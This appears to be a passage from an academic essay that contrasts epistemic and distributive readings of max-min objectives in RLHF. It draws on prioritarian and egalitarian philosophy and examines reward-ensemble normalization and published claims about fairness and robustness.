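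Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, distinguishes two complaints against prioritarians. The first is that they overlook prudential justifications. If the single patient takes B and ends up in bed, the stranger can tell her that B was as good a bet for her as A. The second is that they overlook competing claims. In the group, a person with the very severe impairment has a claim to A that conflicts with someone else's weaker claim to B, whereas the single patient competes with nobody.

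Otsuka and Voorhoeve also argue that, even if the single patient's worse future deserves some extra weight, a loss should count for more when the matching gain goes to someone else. Whatever weight is right for one person would therefore be too low for two.

### Replies from prioritarians

*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) doubts the judgment about the single patient. Treatment A would protect her from the worst version of a life in bed, and Porter finds it quite natural for a stranger to choose it even though the patient is indifferent. People's preferences about their own treatment don't determine what a stranger ought to do. Algander and Reisner add that the argument depends on the assumption that morality and prudence agree when only one person is affected, which prioritarians deny. So the example cannot refute a committed prioritarian, though it may still persuade someone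 who has not yet taken a side.

Derek Parfit, who gave prioritarianism its best-known formulation, replied in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) with a case that falls between the other two. Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10, or very well off, at 80. We can arrange either for him to gain 10 points if he is badly off or for him to gain 11 if he is well off, and we cannot ask him which he would prefer. A variant adds Ted, who is well off if Tom is badly off, and vice versa.

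| People affected | Whom we help | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Tom, if badly off | 20 | 80 |
| Tom | Tom, if well off | 10 | 91 |
| Tom, Ted | Whoever is badly off | 20, 80 | 80, 20 |
| Tom, Ted | Whoever is well off | 10, 91 | 91, 10 |

Otsuka would help whichever man is badly off when the choice is between Tom and Ted, but thinks it reasonable to choose the larger expected benefit when Tom is considered alone. Yet Tom's prospects are the same in both cases. Parfit asks why, if Tom turns out to be badly off and gets nothing, his complaint should be justified only if Ted exists.

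Otsuka holds that expected benefits are a good guide when we have nothing better, but that we should overcome our ignorance where we can. We can do so with two men, because we know that one of them is badly off and that we would help him if we knew who he was. With Tom alone, the policy we would choose with full information depends on which state he is in, so we have only the odds to go on. This explains why the helper might act differently in the two cases, but it does less to answer Tom, whose own life could go equally badly in either.

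Parfit also offers prioritarians a way to accept the shift. Jack, aged 40, is unconscious and needs treatment. One treatment would let him live to 70, and another gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. A prioritarian might think this gamble is just worth taking. In a second case, Jack bears only the possible loss, living to 60 or 70, and another patient, Jill, gets the possible gain, living to 70 or 90. Jack's life expectancy under the gamble is now 65 instead of 75, and Jill's is 80. Prioritarians who also give extra weight to people with poor prospects have less reason to accept this second gamble, and may reject it.

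The amendment works, but it makes the view sensitive to who bears which risk. Calculating Jack's life expectancy requires knowing that both ages are possible for Jack. *In defense of priority (and equality)* similarly concludes that the priority view escapes the objection but becomes less opposed to egalitarianism.

Parfit gives another reason to choose cautiously for someone who cannot be consulted. Many people think it is wrong to take risks for others that they could rationally choose to take themselves. But if the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, Parfit accepts that respect for autonomy can justify giving it. This reason for caution therefore depends on not knowing what the person wants. Similarly, a developer has less reason to be cautious when the user can answer a question.

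To show that priority for the badly off doesn't depend on inequality, Parfit imagines two hells. Fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony in one, and a billion people each suffer one minute in the other. The billion suffer longer in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, and neither hell contains any inequality. Parfit nevertheless thinks the hell with fifteen people is clearly worse. Max-min gives the same ranking, but it would also rate that hell worse than one in which a billion people each suffered for 99 years, a conclusion few prioritarians would accept. O'Brien (2026) continues the dispute in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, which examines a case where prioritarianism can explain an intuitive judgment and egalitarianism seems unable to.

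### Unequal outcomes and unequal chances

Many egalitarians assume that caring about inequality is enough to respect the separateness of persons. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, show that it depends on which inequality they care about. Albert and Bob are ten years old and have poor sight, which gives each a welfare of 0.8. Full sight would be worth 1. Unless a stranger intervenes, one of two equally likely things will happen: a child gains full sight, or a child's sight gets worse. With a loss of 0.1, the possibilities are:

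| What the stranger allows | State 1: Albert, Bob | State 2: Albert, Bob | Expected: Albert, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Albert may gain or lose | 1, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.85, 0.8 |
| Bob may gain, Albert may lose | 0.8, 1 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.75, 0.9 |

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that some losses are small enough for the gamble to be justified when Albert faces both the possible gain and the possible loss, but not when Bob gets the possible gain and Albert the possible loss. Outcome inequality cannot explain this, because both gambles leave one child at 1 and the other at 0.8 in the first state, and one at 0.7 and the other at 0.8 in the second. The gambles differ only in the children's expected welfare, which is more unequal when Bob gets the possible gain.

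They therefore propose that egalitarians object to unequal chances as well as unequal outcomes. They also describe a Competing Claims View, on which inequality matters because it determines how strong each person's claim is, not because it is bad in itself. Either view can explain the shift.

The same test distinguishes between two of the max-min rules in the previous section. Maximizing the lowest expected welfare permits Albert's own gamble, which ties with no change at 0.8, and forbids the divided gamble, which scores 0.75. Maximizing the expected lowest welfare forbids both gambles, since each scores 0.75. With Tom and Ted, however, only the second rule supports helping the badly off man, which scores 20 against 10 for helping the well-off man. Under the first rule, helping the well-off man scores slightly higher, at 50.5 against 50.

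Averaging the two rules doesn't help. Bob's welfare of 0.8 keeps Albert's gain from raising the minimum, so any weight on the expected lowest welfare rules out Albert's own gamble, however small his possible loss. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey avoid this by giving inequality only limited weight, which max-min cannot do.

### Aversion to uncertainty and aversion to inequality

So far the probabilities have been known, but governments often lack them, as the British government did in 2009 when it had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion preparing for a new strain of influenza. Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*, use this example to introduce a theory that combines caution about unknown probabilities with concern about inequality. They hold that this caution is permissible but not required. Their egalitarian goals are to improve people's prospects and final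 welfare, and to reduce inequality in both.

They model caution with a criterion from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The decision maker weights the lowest expected value that the evidence allows by $\alpha$ and the highest by $1-\alpha$. An $\alpha$ above one half expresses aversion to uncertainty. At $\alpha = 1$ the criterion becomes the max-min expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

In Rowe and Voorhoeve's main example, Ann and Bea will go blind without treatment. Blindness would leave each with a lifetime welfare of 50, and a full cure would give 80. A doctor can choose among three treatments:

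- A partial cure gives both of them $65 - c$ for certain, where $c$ is a cost.
- A divided treatment cures exactly one of them, with no information about which.
- A shared treatment cures both or neither, again with no information about the chances.

To see how the two attitudes interact, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6. Each woman's prospect under either uncertain treatment is then worth $0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 80 = 62$. Suppose also that the doctor considers a guaranteed split of 80 and 50 no better than 61 for each woman, and gives equal weight to prospects and to the final distribution.

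Aversion to inequality and aversion to uncertainty are both reasons to prefer the partial cure to the divided treatment, which is worth 61.5, the average of 62 and 61. The doctor would give up as much as 3.5 points per person to avoid the divided treatment. Aversion to inequality alone would justify giving up 2 points, and aversion to uncertainty alone would justify giving up 1.5.

The doctor's two attitudes conflict when she compares the divided treatment with the shared one. Each woman's prospects are the same under both. The divided treatment guarantees inequality, but the doctor knows that exactly one woman will see. The shared treatment avoids inequality but might leave both blind. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the shared treatment is better, with a value of 62 against 61.5. If $\alpha$ rises above about 0.63, the divided one is better. Rowe and Voorhoeve allow either choice, depending on how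 strongly the doctor holds each attitude.

Taking the minimum in both roles hides this conflict. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the value of a distribution is the worse-off woman's welfare, both treatments score 50 throughout, so the rule ranks them equally.

Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, challenges the aversion to uncertainty. Ann now needs two medicines, which Jabarian represents as two draws from urns, with each ball returned after its draw. She recovers if the balls match in colour. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, so two draws from it match half the time. Another has 100 balls in an unknown mixture. If a share $p$ of them are red, two draws match with probability

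$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This probability is 50% when $p$ is one half and higher otherwise. For instance, it is 68% if a fifth of the balls are red. Drawing twice from the unknown urn is therefore never worse, but Jabarian argues that an uncertainty-averse doctor would avoid it.

That follows if the doctor judges each draw separately. If the doctor instead applies the Hurwicz criterion to both draws together, it favors the unknown urn, because the chance of recovery lies between 50% and 100%, which is worth 70% at $\alpha = 0.6$. But the doctor may not stick to this plan. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing another red one could be anything from 1% to 100%, which is worth only about 41% under the criterion. The doctor would then switch to the known urn, where the chance is 50%, although a red ball is if anything evidence that the unknown urn contains many more. Jabarian identifies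 a similar inconsistency in doctors who choose the medicines one at a time, and also questions whether a planner may impose caution on a patient who is known to accept the uncertainty.

This is a serious problem for caution about unknown chances. But it involves only Ann, so it does not weaken Bea's claim when the two women's interests conflict.

### Premises for and against the shift

Otsuka and Voorhoeve need two premises to establish the shift. The first is that expected benefit is a reasonable guide when only one person's welfare is at stake. The second is that a gain to one person does not offset a loss to someone else in the way it could offset a loss in the first person's own prospects. If both are true, a defence of max-min across people does not extend to max-min across hypotheses about one person. Suppose a developer chooses response A from the earlier example and the single user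 turns out to score it at 1. The developer can tell that user that A was the best bet for them on the evidence, but could not give that justification to the ten people who were certain to score A at 1.

A defence of caution does not extend to conflicts between people either. If the doctor learns the exact chances of each treatment, Rowe and Voorhoeve's reason for avoiding uncertainty no longer applies, but Bea still has a claim not to be left blind for Ann's benefit.

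Prioritarians who reject the shift must instead hold that a benefit's moral weight can differ from its prudential value even when only one person is affected, and that this weight depends only on the person's absolute level of welfare. They can then use one rule for both problems, with 0.9 as either the probability that model 1 describes the user or the share of people it describes. The two readings then differ less, except for prioritarians who adopt Parfit's amendment, because they must know which prospects belong to whom.

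Even a single rule of this kind need not be max-min, which also assumes that no gain to the better off can outweigh any loss to the worst-off. If the moral value of a score $x$ is its square root, response A ranks first on both readings. If the value is $-1/x$, which gives low scores more priority, C ranks first. B, the max-min choice, ranks first only if the value is about $-1/x^8$ or steeper. At $-1/x^8$, a small gain at a score of 3 counts roughly 500 times as much as the same gain at 6.

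## How the two readings differ and which claims fail when they are confused

Even a prioritarian who applies one rule to both problems has to know which problem a developer faces, because that determines what data to collect, how to test the policy and what to do when the reward models disagree.

| | Epistemic reading | Distributive reading |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The models converge, and the minimum stops mattering | The models converge to different rewards, and the conflict stays |
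| Adversarial weights | A worst-case belief | Weights on people's welfare |
| Success | A high score under one true reward | A good outcome for the worst-off group |
| Remedies | Ask the person or gather data | Personalize, compensate or negotiate |
| A weight of 1% | Often sensible to ignore | Ignoring it needs a moral defence |

### What more data can settle

In the earlier example, 60% of the population prefer $y$ by three points and 40% prefer $y'$ by three. A developer who mistakes this disagreement for noise trains five reward models, each on its own random sample of the pooled comparisons. With 100 comparisons per model, the lowest of the five estimates of $y$'s lead averages about 0.13. With 10,000 it averages 0.34, close to the pooled lead of 0.37, so taking the minimum hardly matters. A separate reward model for the 40% estimates $y$'s lead at $-3$, and more data make that estimate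 more certain.

Ensemble members can also differ for reasons other than sampling error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that identically trained reward heads on one language model scored the same responses differently, and attributes this to limited data and randomness in training. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring such uncertainty, found that model size and initialization affected the methods' performance most. Ensemble members may therefore still differ after training on a large dataset, even when all the annotators want the same thing. Quadrupling the data should halve the part of the spread that comes from sampling error, but it does not reduce a conflict between groups.

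Developers can also use uncertainty to decide what to ask annotators next. *RewardUQ* describes this as a way to lower the cost of annotation, and it makes sense when there is one target to learn. With several groups, it can direct questions away from the comparisons on which they disagree. If 10,000 annotators split evenly between two responses, the pooled lead is zero with a standard error of only 0.02. An algorithm that looks for uncertain estimates will choose other comparisons, even if the annotators form two camps that disagree completely. To find the camps, the developer has to ask the same people further questions.

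Once the developer knows the groups, the remedies no longer involve gathering information. One remedy is personalization. In the ensembles of Halpern and colleagues, each reward function represents a coherent viewpoint and yields its own policy, so people with different views need not share a policy. Another is compensation. In the example of the hundred people, moving from response B to response A gives the ninety far more in total than the ten lose. If the developer could turn a small part of that gain into some other benefit for the ten, such as free access to a human adviser, everyone might prefer A. Compensation has no counterpart among hypotheses about a single user, because a false hypothesis describes no actual person who could be compensated.

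### What the weights mean

Response B has the highest weighted average only if model 1 gets at most a third of the weight. For a single user, choosing B therefore means acting as if model 1 had at most a one-in-three chance of being right, even though the developer puts that chance at 90%. Evidence about the user can show that this belief is too pessimistic.

For the hundred people, moving from C to B lowers the ninety's total by 180 points and raises the ten's total by 10. The same weights therefore imply that a point for one of the ten is worth at least 18 points for one of the ninety. No evidence about the population can refute that ratio, so someone who objects to it has to argue that the ten do not deserve so much priority.

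On either reading, the weights that support the best policy usually involve more than one reward model. For film reviews, for example, Wang and colleagues found weights of 0.386 and 0.614. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) suggests a shortcut for MaxMin-RLHF, stating that all the weight falls on a single "least favorable reward model," which a developer could identify in advance. That is true of the minimum for a fixed policy, but not in general of the weights that support the best policy.

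Training on a single least favourable reward model can leave one group much worse off than the max-min policy would. Suppose one group scores two responses at 1.5 and $-1.5$, the other group has the opposite scores, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model chooses each response half the time. The two reward models tie as least favourable. Training on either one alone gives its group's preferred response a probability of 95% and leaves the other group with a KL-regularised value of $-1.86$. Training on the equal-weight average of the two models produces the max-min policy, which gives each group a value of 0.

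The contrast between the readings is clearest when one model has a small weight. Suppose the developer has only 1% credence in model 2. If A is five points better than B for the user under model 1, B has the higher expected value only if A is more than 495 points worse under model 2. The developer can sensibly ignore model 2 unless the potential loss is that large.

Suppose instead that model 2 describes 1% of a million users. Ten thousand people are then certain to do badly under A. A utilitarian can still defend A by adding up everyone's gains, but this is a moral argument about whose losses count. The developer also can't dismiss the 1% as careless if their answers are consistent. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) objects to standard training because it makes a group's influence depend on how often its preferences appear in the data, even when each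 group is internally consistent. It adds that in AI agents, which use reward models to guide many successive actions, the same minority can lose out at every step.

A service with many users can turn one case into the other. If each of a million users independently has a 1% chance of fitting model 2, about 10,000 of them almost certainly do. The developer can't identify them yet, but is no longer taking a risk for just one person. If nothing distinguished them beforehand, the developer can still say that A was the best bet for each of them, which is the justification Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept for a single patient. But if they share a dialect or a disability that the developer failed to record, many of them never had a real chance of benefiting from A.

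### The added constant

Max-min compares scores across reward models, but Bradley-Terry comparisons determine only the differences between scores within each model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an added constant, which no amount of comparison data can determine. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and call the minimum and the median across models "meaningless" if the models have different constants.

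In the example of responses A, B and C, adding 4 to every score under model 2 gives A (9, 5), B (4, 8) and C (6, 7). The lowest scores are now 5, 4 and 6, so the max-min choice switches from B to C, although model 2 predicts the same choices as before. Among fixed responses, B wins if the added constant is below 1, C wins between 1 and 5, and A wins above 5. Adding a constant to one model's scores does not change which response has the highest weighted average, because it raises every response's average equally.

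On the epistemic reading, more data help by bringing the models to agree on the differences in reward between responses, even though the data don't reveal the constant. Once the models agree on every difference, each one equals the true reward plus its own constant. The model with the lowest constant then gives the minimum for every response, so the minimum ranks the responses correctly. Group models never agree on the differences, so their constants still affect which response is chosen.

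A pessimistic method may have to handle the additive constant in the reward just to be well defined. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), an imagined adversary chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst, but is penalized if that function fits the comparisons badly. With no further restriction, the adversary could subtract a million points from every score without increasing the penalty. The objective therefore subtracts the score of a comparison policy under the same reward function, which cancels any constant.

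Several normalizations work by subtracting something from each model's scores. They don't agree on the best response:

| Subtract from each model's scores | Lowest score: A, B, C | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 4, 3 | B |
| The model's lowest score | 0, 0, 2 | C |
| Its average score | −1.7, −2.3, −0.3 | C |
| Its highest score | −3, −5, −3 | A or C |
| Its score for B | −3, 0, −1 | B |
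| Its score for A | 0, −5, −3 | A |

Subtracting the average is similar to the approach of Eisenstein and colleagues, who push the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which chooses what preference data to collect, also pulls each ensemble member's scores toward zero. Otherwise, two members could agree on every difference between responses but give scores eight points apart, and a developer looking at the variance would see great uncertainty about every response. The correction is sensible for models that estimate one target. When applied to groups, however, it assumes that the typical response serves them all equally well, so it erases the disadvantage of a group that most responses serve badly.

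Without a drift penalty, the normalization that Wang and colleagues use amounts to subtracting each model's highest score. Max-min then minimizes the largest shortfall from these highest scores. When the models represent groups, the shortfall measures how much each group gives up by sharing a policy. A group for which every available response is almost equally bad gives up little, so it gets little priority.

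The last two rows of the table follow a general pattern. If the developer subtracts a baseline response's score under each model, the baseline scores 0 under every model, and another response can beat it only by scoring higher under all of them. For a single user, this is a cautious and fairly natural rule, since the current policy changes only if the new one is better under every hypothesis. When the models represent groups, the same rule gives each group a veto. If the current policy is A, which the ten people score at 1, the ninety can block any change that would help the ten.

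*SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that each group's comparisons leave an additive constant in its reward undetermined, but holds that the paper's linear model makes scores comparable across groups. In this model, a reward is a weighted sum of features with no added constant. This fixes a zero point, but one that depends on how the developer defines the features. Suppose a group loses one point of reward for every hundred words. If the feature is length, a review of 400 words scores $-4$. If the feature is length minus 500 words, the same review scores 1. Both definitions predict the same choices, but the group may be worst off under only one of them.

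The size of a point can also differ between groups. If a fifth of a group's answers are random clicks, a true lead of three points is estimated as 1.8. A developer could rescale every group's scores to have the same spread, but then a nearly indifferent group would count as much as one with a lot at stake. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that naively normalizing rewards with different scales can unintentionally favour some preferences over others.

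Measurements on an absolute scale avoid some of these difficulties. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models have no free constant if they are trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual. To compare groups, a developer could look for an outcome that means much the same to everyone, such as whether students who qualify for financial aid learn about it. But choosing that outcome still requires judging what matters to people.

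### The place of the minimum

With comparable scores, the result still depends on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging over prompts. Consider two policies and two equally common prompts:

| Policy | Prompt 1: models 1, 2 | Prompt 2: models 1, 2 | Minimum of averages | Average of minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

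The minimum of averages prefers X, by 5 to 4, and the average of minimums prefers Y, by 4 to 0. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big],$$

so taking the minimum first is always at least as pessimistic.

If the models are complete rival accounts of one user, and one of them is right, X is the better policy. Under either account, X gives the user 10 on one prompt and 0 on the other, an average of 5. The average of minimums for X is 0, which would be correct only if model 2 were right about the first prompt and model 1 about the second, and that contradicts both accounts.

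Reward ensembles rarely fit that description, because their members make different mistakes on different responses and perhaps no member is right throughout. Model 1 may overrate X on the first prompt while model 2 overrates it on the second. If X is really worth 0 on both, the minimum of averages is 5, whereas the average of minimums is 0, the correct value. Coste and colleagues take the minimum separately for each response, which suits errors of this kind. But their method may reject good policies like X when one member is right throughout.

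Two groups that each use the system for both prompts might well agree to X as a bargain. MaxMin-RLHF permits such bargains, but the question-level minimum that Srewa and colleagues tested rules them out.

The bargain is fair only if a good answer to one prompt can make up for a bad answer to the other. Some members of a group may only ever ask about the topic on which their group loses, and averaging over the group's prompts hides their losses. Some failures are also too serious to offset, since a good film recommendation doesn't make up for dangerous medical advice. In these cases a developer has reason to set a minimum standard for each prompt, even on the distributive reading.

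The added constants matter less if the developer averages before taking the minimum, because then only each model's average constant affects the result. If the developer takes the minimum first, the scales have to agree on every prompt.

### Claims that mix robustness and fairness

Suppose ninety of a hundred people prefer a new policy to the old one. If all hundred answers are noisy reports of what one user wants, the 90% win rate is strong evidence that the policy has improved. If the answers come from people with different values, we can't tell from the win rate whether the new policy has harmed the other ten. Published claims about robustness and fairness often rely on evidence that is appropriate for only one of these readings.

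Chakraborty and colleagues present higher win rates for minorities as evidence that MaxMin-RLHF is robust and fair. Results for each group are the right kind of evidence for fairness, despite the small samples and the missing baseline. These results do not test robustness to faulty reward models, because the clustering algorithm put every annotator in the correct group and GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results. A robustness test would assign some annotators to the wrong groups, or corrupt one group's reward model, and measure how far each group's true score falls.

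Ramesh and colleagues use a worst-case objective and write that their policies "guarantee equitable performance across all groups." Their evidence is a model's loss and accuracy in predicting survey answers from five countries. This evidence supports a claim that the method handles groups whose answers are hard to learn. Supporting a claim about equity would require people in each country to judge how well the policy's responses serve them.

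*SharedRep-RLHF* comes closer to matching the claim with the evidence. When the minority's share of the film-review data fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's score dropped by 12.3% under MaxMin-RLHF and 5.5% under the new method. The paper describes the smaller drop as greater robustness. Reducing the share made the developer more uncertain about the minority, and the test measured the effect on the minority's score. A full test of a max-min objective would also compare the lowest group score at each share, whichever group it belongs to.

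Other robustness tests do not involve groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* first trains a reward model for the worst data distribution within a chosen radius of the training data, then trains a policy for the worst distribution of prompts. The second step uses a single reward model, so it cannot represent two groups that score the same response differently. The first step may also fail to protect a minority if the radius is small. If distance is the share of comparisons that must change, the radius must be at least 0.99 to include a population made up entirely of a 1% group.

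*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on labels from an equal mixture of two rewards, such as honesty and complexity, and tests on mixtures ranging from one reward alone to the other alone. The robust methods often hold up better than ordinary DPO as the mixture changes. This is good evidence about robustness to an unknown mix of aims. It would also bear on fairness if each reward measured a real group's welfare and the study reported the lower of the two scores at the extremes.

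*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats disagreement between people as evidence of error in the reward. It models annotators' ratings as noisy samples of one proxy reward, assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong this reward can be, and lowers each action's score according to its uncertainty. If the ratings reflect different values, discounting disagreement can hurt everyone. Suppose half the people rate one action at 9 and the other half rate it at 5, while everyone rates a second action at 4. With a penalty equal to the variance, the first action scores 3 and the second scores 4, so the method chooses the second even though everyone prefers the first. A study of such a method should therefore report what each side gains or loses when the policy avoids divisive actions.

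The reverse mistake is to treat differences between trained models as differences between people. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* traces the disagreement in its ensemble to limited data and randomness in training, yet says it reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences." Fang and colleagues place the ensemble of Coste and colleagues among methods for pluralistic preferences, but its members all learned from one gold reward model, and the only disagreement in their data came from randomly flipped labels. To show that an ensemble captures several points of view, researchers would have to test whether its members predict the choices of different people.

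Some research offers fairness as evidence of reliability. *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* (2025) proposes making a reward model's scores carry as little information as possible about sensitive categories. It reports lower bias on tests of stereotypes and smaller disparities between categories of harm. Yet a reward model that gave every response the same score would satisfy this constraint perfectly and be useless. Evidence of reliability would also have to show how well the scores track true quality, especially after a policy has been trained against them.

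"Fairness" may also refer to kinds of data rather than people. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) finds that a reward model gives higher average scores to the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF than to the harmlessness data, and calls this unfair. The two datasets contain different prompts, and Bradley-Terry comparisons only relate responses to the same prompt, so the preference data do not determine the gap between the averages. The gap could come from the arbitrary constants that can be added to each prompt's rewards without affecting the comparisons. Even if the gap were real, showing that anyone was treated worse would require comparing outcomes for the people who ask each kind of question.

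Finally, an equal result can still be a bad one. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a fairness index that rises as the groups' rewards for a response become more similar. The index would be higher for two groups that both score 0.3 than for two groups that score 0.7 and 0.9. The relevant measure for a max-min objective is the lowest group's alignment score, which the study also reports as about 0.89 to 0.94 for its preferred adaptive rule.

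### What shared algorithms leave undecided

A designer of optimization algorithms could reply that the distinction makes no difference to their work, because the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest minimum score across $K$ scoring functions. Relabelling the functions from "hypotheses" to "groups" would not change the policy it finds.

The two readings share optimization methods, so a faster algorithm for one may well be faster for the other. Cousins shows that standard max-min techniques can optimize a wide range of fair and robust objectives, for example by alternating between steps that improve the decision and steps that make the weights more adverse. Some allocation problems reduce to linear programming, which computers solve quickly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses max-min to stop policies from exploiting flaws in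 a reward function. Its convergence proof relies on general-utility reinforcement learning, a theory for objectives more complicated than a sum of rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues connect their egalitarian objective to the same theory.

The reply assumes that the developer has already chosen the scoring functions, put them on a common scale and decided where to take the minimum. Whether later shortcuts are justified can also depend on the reading. To save computation, a developer with ten reward models might drop the two that fit the data worst. This is reasonable if the models represent hypotheses, but if they represent groups, a poor fit may only mean that those groups' members supplied few comparisons, and dropping the models removes those people from the minimum.

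Sometimes the two readings call for different objectives. *Sail into the Headwind* penalizes the adversary for choosing a reward function that fits the comparisons badly, which is appropriate when one true reward function generated them. But suppose the comparisons come from the population that splits 60 to 40. The average loss per comparison is 0.68 for the pooled lead of 0.37, 1.28 for the majority's true lead of 3, and 1.82 for the minority's true lead of $-3$. The minority's reward function gets the largest penalty, so if the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the method will ignore the minority because its preferences are unusual.
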